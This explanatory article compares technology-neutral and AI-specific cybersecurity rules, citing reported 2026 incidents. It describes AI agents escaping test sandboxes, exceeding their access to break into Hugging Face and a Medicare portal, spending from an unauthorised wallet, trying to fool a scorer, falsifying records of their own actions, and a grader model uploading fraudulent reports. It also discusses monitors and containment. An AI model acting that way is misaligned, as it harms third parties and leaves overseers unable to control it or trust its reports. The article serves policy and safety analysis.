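# Technology-neutral and technology-specific rules for AI cybersecurity

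## What is a technology-neutral security rule, and what is a technology-specific one?

A security rule is a legal duty to protect computer systems, the information on them, or the people those systems could harm. A technology-neutral rule names an activity, a risk or a result. For example, it might require anyone who keeps medical records to stop strangers from reading them, whether the records are on paper, on a server or in some later technology. A technology-specific rule names a particular technology or technique, and one that names artificial intelligence is AI-specific. The choice between the two has been urgent for lawmakers in the United States since the summer of 2026, when the public learned that AI models under test at large developers had broken into other organisations' computers.

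The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit group that campaigns for civil liberties online, wants Congress to build on long-standing security practice. In September 2026 Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, urged lawmakers to aim any new legislation at the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from the break-ins and to close gaps in existing law. They judged that familiar measures, such as stronger monitoring and sandboxing (running a test inside an isolated computing environment), could have prevented or softened the best-known case, the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The EFF's objection to the alternative is that rules written only for today's AI will become obsolete. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, the case is this:

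1. AI changes fast.
2. A rule fitted to AI as it is today stops working as AI changes.
3. Sound security practice changes slowly.
4. So a mandate (a legal duty with a penalty or some other legal consequence behind it) should rest on that practice, and will last longer if it does.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI changes fast, but someone can share the EFF's worry about obsolescence and still want a law that mentions AI. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security-testing company HackerOne, takes this position in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*. She says a regulation can take years to develop in Washington or a European capital, and the technology may have made it irrelevant by then. She faults regulators for concentrating on today's technologies when they could design measures that withstand change. Yet she also wants baseline standards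 for all AI systems, along with continuous testing of the kind that HackerOne sells.

Security practice does seem to change more slowly. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), a technologist with nearly thirty years in the industry lists the concerns that remain essential in the age of AI: managing who has access to what, giving each user or program only the access its work requires (least privilege), protecting data, securing suppliers, fixing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Security staff would have recognised all of these long before chatbots. But the writer adds that autonomous systems raise a further question, whether their intended capabilities could produce unacceptable outcomes. An AI model that is good at hacking might cause a security incident while doing exactly what its makers intended, which is rare for a payroll program.

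That shows the list is missing a premise, which is that the old practice covers the new danger. Without it, the conclusion isn't worth much, because a mandate can last for decades without protecting anyone from current threats. Security mandates are also limited in scope. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices as Congress debates who should control the most advanced AI. Even a durable security mandate will do little for a lawmaker whose main fear is what a perfectly secure company might choose to build.

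### Trigger and duty

Every rule has a trigger, which determines who or what it applies to, and a duty, which determines what they must do. How quickly a rule written for today's AI stops working depends on which part mentions AI. Each part may or may not name a technology, so there are four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The duty names a result or a general practice | The duty names a technology or technique |
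|---|---|---|
| **The trigger names an activity or risk** | Any company whose secrets would endanger the public if stolen must open them only to staff who need them. | Any company that takes card payments must scramble card numbers with one named encryption algorithm. |
| **The trigger names a technology** | Any company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must keep outsiders from copying its confidential files. | Any company that offers a chatbot must filter hidden instructions out of the web pages that the chatbot reads. |

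Only the rule about dangerous secrets is entirely technology-neutral. The other three are technology-specific, but they will go out of date in different ways. The card-payment rule will cover the right companies for as long as people pay by card, but it will fail once someone breaks the algorithm. The rule about large training runs may soon cover the wrong companies because it selects them by number of operations, but keeping outsiders away from confidential files will remain good advice.

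The EFF's argument is mostly about the duty. A law requiring AI companies to follow established security practice would have a trigger that names AI and a duty that doesn't. The EFF's post is concerned with an AI developer or deployer that runs a test or task with a high likelihood of causing harm, which combines a technology and a risk in one trigger. Much of the apparent disagreement between supporters of "neutral" and "AI-specific" legislation is therefore about what AI companies should have to do, and both sides accept that the law can single those companies out.

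Triggers that name AI also differ from one another. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. The article argues that if rules depend on model labels, benchmark scores or a single threshold of human-level ability, developers will spend years debating definitions while they keep releasing systems. It proposes basing rules instead on the login credentials, ability to run code, network access and permission to spend money that a company gives an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own over many steps. These powers are easier to observe, since a system either can or cannot reach a protected database.

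A trigger of that sort could omit the word "AI" and lose almost nothing, because a conventional script with the same credentials can do similar damage. This appeals to anyone worried that the law will become obsolete, but it could make the law too broad. Much ordinary business software already logs in to databases and makes payments, and a law that covered all of it would burden thousands of firms that lawmakers did not intend to regulate.

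Another way to keep a trigger current is to define it relative to the state of the art. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes frontier developers as those building systems that match or exceed the most advanced models available at the time and that pose elevated risks if misused, stolen or compromised. This definition is specific to AI but not to the AI of 2025. Using it in a statute would weaken the premise that AI-specific rules must become outdated, but an official would have to decide repeatedly which models count.

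The labels can mislead. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar says technology-specific rules have done the most to address AI harms so far, citing the Take It Down Act of 2025, a federal law on intimate images shared without consent. But the law covers such images generally, including AI-generated deepfakes. Judged by what triggers it, it looks closer to a technology-neutral rule that also covers AI. The scholar's proposal goes further in that direction, starting from the interests the law protects, such as privacy and safety, and letting those shape obligations across all AI technologies.

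### Rigid duties and open-ended ones

"Technology-neutral" and "flexible" mean different things, though people often use the first to mean the second. A law requiring every hospital to cancel a departing employee's access within twenty-four hours would be technology-neutral, but it would leave no discretion. A law requiring every frontier AI developer to take reasonable care of its models would be technology-specific because it names AI, yet it would leave nearly everything open. The terms are easy to confuse because an exact instruction often has to name a technique, as the card-payment rule in the table does.

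Mitch and colleagues, who compared US security regimes in industries from nuclear power to health care, distinguish three kinds of requirement by how tightly they bind.

In RAND's account, a **prescriptive** requirement specifies exactly how an organisation must implement a security control, such as encryption or access restrictions, and often demands the same from everyone. This rigidity is meant to leave little room for interpretation and give a predictable level of security, which matters most where a lapse would have serious consequences or where all the regulated firms work in much the same environment.

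An **outcome-based** requirement specifies the result to achieve but not how to achieve it. The US programme for high-risk chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, consisted of 18 performance standards of this kind.

A **risk-informed** requirement is stricter where the assessed risk is higher. One of the schemes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI would sort developers who want to sell to the federal government into high, medium and low tiers, and scale the requirements to the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure.

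Many of the regimes RAND reviewed mix the types. The US health information rules under HIPAA, a 1996 act, combine prescriptive provisions with attention to risk and outcomes. RAND's most demanding proposal for AI, a regime that Congress would create and a new federal institute would run, uses all three types.

Rules that specify outcomes may be more durable, but their open wording can leave firms unsure what the law requires. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US policy research group, cites research in its comments to regulators showing that such ambiguity reduces investment in security, since uncertain firms have reason to wait. The group prefers stable definitions supported by technical standards. It also cites trade secret law, where a duty to take "reasonable measures" has guided companies without rigid technical rules, so vague wording is evidently tolerable in some settings.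 Nobody has a firm answer on which type of requirement produces the best security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine this from their cases because too little public data exists on how well the regulated firms perform.

### Security standards and their legal force

The EFF would base a law on long-standing practice, which exists partly as habits among security staff and partly in writing. The written part is mostly security standards, which are published sets of practices or requirements that a recognised body maintains.

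The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes two of the best-known security standards. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a fairly short set of security goals that any organisation can adopt. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a long catalogue of individual safeguards for information systems. A third frequently cited standard, ISO/IEC 27001, is published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members represent individual countries. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, and independent auditors certify organisations against it.

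None of these documents is binding by itself. A company may ignore the Cybersecurity Framework unless a statute, regulation or contract requires it to comply. *Filling AI's Cybersecurity Best Practice Gap*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, separates government regulations from voluntary best practices but notes that a government may require its agencies or suppliers to follow a framework. The US Department of Defense does this through a contract clause that requires firms handling certain defence information to adopt cybersecurity standards. In the electricity industry, the change from voluntary to mandatory standards came by statute. Mitch and colleagues recount how an industry body ran voluntary reliability standards for years, found that some companies did not fully follow them, and asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

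NIST's guidance owes some of its good reputation to being voluntary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make it compulsory. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October 2026 commentary from a libertarian think tank, welcomes a Senate proposal to rely on NIST for AI standards because NIST usually works with companies, revises its guidance continually and leaves it optional. If the same guidance carried penalties, companies would have more reason to fight over each revision, and NIST might revise more cautiously. The process could then become slow without the steadiness that the EFF values in security practice.

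"Established practice" also does not yet refer to a single text. Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various sources, including SP 800-53, an accounting body's criteria for auditing service companies and guidance from the US National Security Agency. Lawmakers would have to choose among these or let companies choose. Adopting a standard also does not by itself make an organisation secure. In Singapore, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, gaps in monitoring have persisted even at organisations that formally adopted security-management standards.

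### Three ways for a rule to become obsolete

A rule becomes obsolete when it stops doing its job because circumstances have changed. A rule that was badly aimed from the start has a different defect, though the two are easy to confuse after a few years. Obsolescence takes three forms.

A technology-specific rule may miss the risk. After a law on large training runs takes effect, engineers might learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation. Those models would fall below the law's threshold, and their developers would have no obligations under it.

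The rule may require useless work. If computing becomes so cheap that harmless models cross the same threshold, their developers must meet duties that protect nobody. Technology-neutral duties can become useless too. A law that makes all office staff change their passwords every ninety days still costs money after security specialists have stopped recommending the practice.

The rule may *block better measures*. Once attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a requirement that a named employee approve every software repair before installation blocks automatic repairs that would have fixed the flaw in time.

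The last two examples name no technology more exotic than a password, which is a reason to be careful about combining the EFF's second and third premises. AI can make a rule obsolete even if the rule doesn't mention AI, by changing what attackers and defenders can do. Neglect can also make a rule obsolete. The chemical-plant standards were very open-ended, but an independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated the supporting cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants found the standards no longer relevant to them.

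Some of the three failures are also noticed sooner than others. Companies complain when a rule makes them do useless work or keeps them from better tools, but not when it stops applying to them, so lawmakers tend to discover a missed risk after the harm. Because a lack of complaints can hide a failure, a statute's age is poor evidence that it works well. A sufficiently vague duty can survive for half a century because nobody is ever clearly in breach of it.

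### What a frontier developer has to protect

Whether a rule misses the risk depends on what the risk is. A frontier developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and without any safeguards the developer placed around it. RAND's work on AI security started with the theft of weights, including by hostile states.

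The developer's research systems surround the weights. They consist of the computers on which staff train and test models, the training data, and the designs for the next model. Both intruders and models can steal from these systems or sabotage them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models, running with reduced safeguards during internal hacking tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

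Finally, a developer's tests could harm outsiders, and this is the harm the developer has the least interest of its own in preventing. A company that loses its weights has lost something it paid for, whereas an escaped test damages somebody else. Mitch and colleagues observe that firms may lack sufficient incentive to invest in security when a breach hurts external parties more than the firm itself. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), a follow-up to the September post, reports that AI developers failed to detect most of the 2026 break-ins until long afterwards because they were not adequately watching their systems during tests. A duty to keep intruders out would not have covered that failure, but a duty to keep one's own systems from breaking into other people's would have, and lawmakers could write that duty without mentioning AI.

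## Would established security practice have prevented the 2026 incidents at AI companies?

The EFF's argument holds only if established security practice covers the new danger, and the break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence available on whether it does. The attack on Hugging Face is the most thoroughly documented of these. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of AI models, published their own findings the same day.

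### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct access to the internet. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, played a smaller part and also ran with reduced safeguards.

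ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they began exchanging messages and reached the public internet. The unsolved 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

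Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI staff connected that activity to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

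OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher separately spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They were unpaid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions.

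The outside investigation was limited. Its three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they flagged any redaction important to their conclusions. More importantly, they studied how the agents in the transcripts behaved. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues base their case for long-standing practice on both reports, but the evidence about which safeguards failed comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

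### Which safeguards were missing or weak

In its account, OpenAI is fairly frank about the gaps. Some involve measures any security department would recognise, and others involve measures that make sense only for AI models.

| Safeguard | State at the time of the tests | Older than AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents had no direct connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that did | Yes |
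| Separate credentials for separate tasks | Many research tasks used the same credentials until early July | Yes |
| Rules for escalating warnings | Staff saw warning signs from late May and let the tests continue or resume | Yes |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI used it elsewhere, but not on these tests | No |
| Filters and instructions that keep models within bounds | OpenAI left out the ones that protect its commercial products | No |

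OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July response did not know the extent of the agents' communication or why it mattered.

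Better monitoring alone may not have prevented the attack. Conventional monitoring raised an alarm two weeks earlier, but the people who received it made the wrong decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test, which is a fair criticism of the days of the attack itself. When the earlier alarm was raised, however, a legal duty to monitor would have done little good without a duty to act on the result. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

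OpenAI's strongest claim about prevention concerns a newer kind of monitoring, in which automated monitors scan a model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on an incident would be expected to catch that incident. Even with a day's notice, somebody would have had to stop the test to prevent the attack, and nobody had done so on 27 June.

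OpenAI deliberately left some protections out of the tests. In experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But a test of maximum hacking ability needs a model that is free to hack, so the containment around the test has to make up for the missing protections, which it failed to do in July.

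### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

OpenAI took about a week to learn of the attack on Hugging Face, but far longer to notice a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was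 sent.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's September email, quoted by Information Age, said the agent had also read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file there. The company found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans to require companies to report such breaches. Reporting is currently voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament, according to The Standard's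 *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A stricter sandbox is a less obvious remedy for the Medicare breach than for the Hugging Face attack, because the Medicare agent's task was to look things up online. OpenAI nevertheless took a similar step after a series of such cases, blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's technical report describes a controlled service that can supply stored copies of web pages for research that needs them. Established practice therefore does offer a remedy, though it makes the test less realistic. Government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

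Late discovery was common. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, and Forlini notes that the company did not find or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model spent cryptocurrency on 26 June from a wallet its testers had not given it, and OpenAI noticed in September. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. These cases support McKinney and Python's November complaint about inadequate monitoring.

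Anthropic's case supports this too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left one of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet, and three of its models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic says it ran these tests without the monitoring it normally uses against misuse. OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review transcripts from more than 141,000 runs. It began on 23 July and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google has also admitted that a model reached real companies' systems during tests, making it at least the fourth large developer to admit this, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

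### Old methods or new ones?

Writing for the EFF, McKinney and Python argue that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions that would probably have prevented the breaches. Many security practitioners agree. *An AI Security Facepalm*, from the industry analysts at Forrester, describes how the models escaped through one small exception in the network rules. OpenAI concedes much of this. Its technical report says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

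The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI did not use them. They also think companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they deny that AI control is "just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods to a new domain". AI control means measures outside a model that stop it from doing harm, as opposed to alignment, which changes the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think control still needs new research, usable tools built from existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt the tools. If they are right, the practice that a law should rest on is still changing, which makes it less likely that such a law would age well, as the EFF hopes.

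Part of the disagreement arises because "known" security measures include both old and recent ones. Sandboxes and network monitoring are old, while automated scanning of a model's reasoning is recent, as is having a second model review an agent's risky actions before they take effect. A mandate that listed only the old measures would have required OpenAI to separate its credentials and isolate its tests properly, but it might not have required the monitoring that OpenAI now says would have given it a day's warning.

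The July events offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's caution. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws. After the rebuild in early July, they regained internet access within two days. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This is a concern for any monitoring that relies on such records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says collaboration and concealment are making agents harder to contain with traditional approaches.

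The EFF's side can reply that security specialists have assumed for decades that any single barrier may contain an undiscovered flaw, which is why they build several independent ones. OpenAI's tests depended heavily on one shared service, and much of its repair programme adds independent layers around the tests. This suggests that the unknown flaws are evidence that OpenAI had too few barriers, and only weak evidence against barriers in general. The reply is persuasive about what happened in July but less so about future incidents, because nobody knows how many layers a far more capable group of agents could get through at once.

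The 2026 incidents show little about how established security practice would perform against later AI systems if a company applied it in full, because the companies involved mostly hadn't followed it. The public cases are also a skewed sample, since they come from places where the defences failed. To judge whether the defences are sufficient, outsiders would need results from well-defended tests in which capable agents looked for a way out and did not find one.

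OpenAI's repairs may eventually produce such results. The latest case on its October list dates from 6 October, after the company had begun tightening its controls. It became public within ten days, whereas the June cases took months. The model at fault, an automated grader that OpenAI uses to assess other models, had tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

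## What do AI-specific laws require on security, and how can they go out of date?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law in force on the security of frontier AI models. New York and Illinois have passed near-copies of it, and the European Union's AI Act also contains cybersecurity rules. All these laws use AI-specific criteria to define when they apply, but the duties they impose are largely ordinary security practices applied to AI companies. The criteria are therefore more likely to go out of date than the duties.

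### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, places its security duty on "large frontier developers". The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. This count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

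Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. Another is how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A third is how it handles risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

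The company decides what those practices are. SB 53 doesn't require encryption, access control, monitoring or any other particular safeguard, and it sets no minimum level of security. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law names no technique that could become outdated, but a company whose framework promises little doesn't have to do much to comply.

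The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same trigger as California's law and almost the same clause on weights. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days from discovery in California.

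On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed what law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the trigger and the weights clause. From 2028, it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year who has no financial interest in the company. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. Because the company still writes the framework, an audit can more easily show that it broke its commitments than that those commitments were weak.

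The three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an intruder could copy all of a company's weights without creating a duty to report if nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also qualifies, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would be a borderline case at best. METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but nobody was injured and a company could plausibly deny that the episode came close to catastrophe. The definitions were just as narrow when the laws passed, so their narrowness is not a result of the laws going out of date.

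### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has one cybersecurity duty for risky uses of AI and another for the most capable models.

Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI in critical infrastructure and AI that determines access to education (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Once the duties for these systems begin to apply, Article 15 will require the systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". These requirements would make sense for any computer system, but Article 15 also lists attacks specific to AI that the solutions must address "where appropriate".

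Article 55 concerns general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

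Companies with such models must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's text of *Recital 115*, a preamble that explains this duty, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as security policies and physical and digital access controls. This goes well beyond the weights clause in the state laws. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply, and its safety and security chapter also covers insider risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

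Separated into triggers and duties, the laws look like this:

| Law | Trigger | Security duty | AI-specific part of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10²⁶ training operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the protection of unreleased weights | The asset to protect |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | Resist outsiders' attempts to alter the system | A list of attacks on AI |
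| AI Act, Article 55 | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The asset to protect |

The duties in the duty column would be familiar to a security manager from the 1990s, and only the assets and attacks in the last column would be new. The EFF's concern about rules written for today's AI therefore applies mainly to these laws' definitions and thresholds, and to the list in Article 15.

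### Definitions that assume one kind of AI

A broad definition of AI can stay current as the technology changes. The AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls this definition future-proof and, to his surprise, technology neutral. It covers the language models behind chatbots, simpler machine learning, and symbolic AI, whose answers stay within what its programmers specified. California and New York define "artificial intelligence model" in similar terms.

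When lawmakers narrow a definition to target dangerous models, they can leave some dangerous models out. The state laws apply only to foundation models, defined as those trained on a broad data set, general in their output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Suppose a company used 10²⁷ operations to train a model only on software flaws and the code that exploits them. Even if the model were the best in the world at hacking, the company could argue that the laws didn't cover it because its training data was narrow.

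Caputo points out that the AI Act's rules for the most capable AI apply to models, although systems and agents may now be the more significant source of risk. An agent's abilities depend partly on the tools, memory and network access built around the model, and those can change while the model stays the same. The July attack involved about 700 agents, many of which shared what they had learned, so their combined ability was not a property of any one model's weights.

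This matters less when a company is already covered for other reasons. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe how it manages risks from internal use of its frontier models, however many copies it runs at once. It matters more for a firm that builds powerful agents on another company's model and has never trained a frontier model itself, because that firm has no duties under SB 53.

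Vague terms are also a problem. Caputo finds it unclear whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2, language models from 2020 and 2019, would count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. He expects officials to rely on the threshold of 10²⁵ more heavily than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only part of the trigger with a definite cutoff.

### What a compute threshold measures

Lawmakers chose training computation as a trigger because it used to be a good guide to what a model could do. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the amount of data and computation used to train it, so a regulator who knew the size of a planned training run could roughly predict how well the model would perform. Very large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so few companies could attempt them and officials could keep track of those that did.

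*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects training figures for four well-known models. DeepSeek and Meta published the figures for their own models, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated them for OpenAI's two.

| Model | Training operations | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 times | 0.03 times |
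| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 times | 0.21 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times | 0.38 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 times | 0.66 times |

On these figures, none of the four would be a frontier model under the state laws. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, would cross the state threshold only if its true number of operations were about 50% above Epoch's estimate. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of another model, but the clause on weights protects only those of frontier models. Three of the four exceed the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, at a third of that number of operations.

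A threshold can miss the risk because a model can gain ability in two main ways without many more operations in training.

A compute threshold can go out of date when later training makes a model much more capable with little extra compute. California's drafters anticipated later training by counting it toward SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a hypothetical model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and another 5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, making it a frontier model under the law. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to make good use of more computation can bring large gains with very little computing power. If that training took only 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 6.1 × 10²⁵, and a much more capable model would remain well below the threshold. Distillation, in which a small model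 learns from a larger one and keeps much of its ability, further weakens the link between operations and danger.

The other way is to use more computation at inference, when the model is being used. A developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times, or let it reason for longer before it answers. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses heavy computation at inference. That is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one, and neither threshold counts computation after training ends. Ansari's figures are illustrative, not measured, so they don't show how often such a swap is possible or for which dangerous abilities.

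*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the two quantities together. Its measure, which it calls imperfect, is a weighted sum of logarithms. If T is the number of training operations and U the number spent on a task at use, a model's score is

a × log₁₀(T) + b × log₁₀(U)

where a and b are weights that researchers would have to estimate. Suppose both weights are 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that spends 10¹⁵ on a task scores 26 + 15 = 41. A model trained with 10²⁴ reaches the same score by spending 10¹⁷, because a hundred times more computation at use makes up for a hundred times less in training. If b is only one half, the first model scores 33.5, and the second must spend 10¹⁹ operations to match it, ten thousand times as many as the first. How badly today's thresholds miss the risk therefore depends a great deal on the weights.

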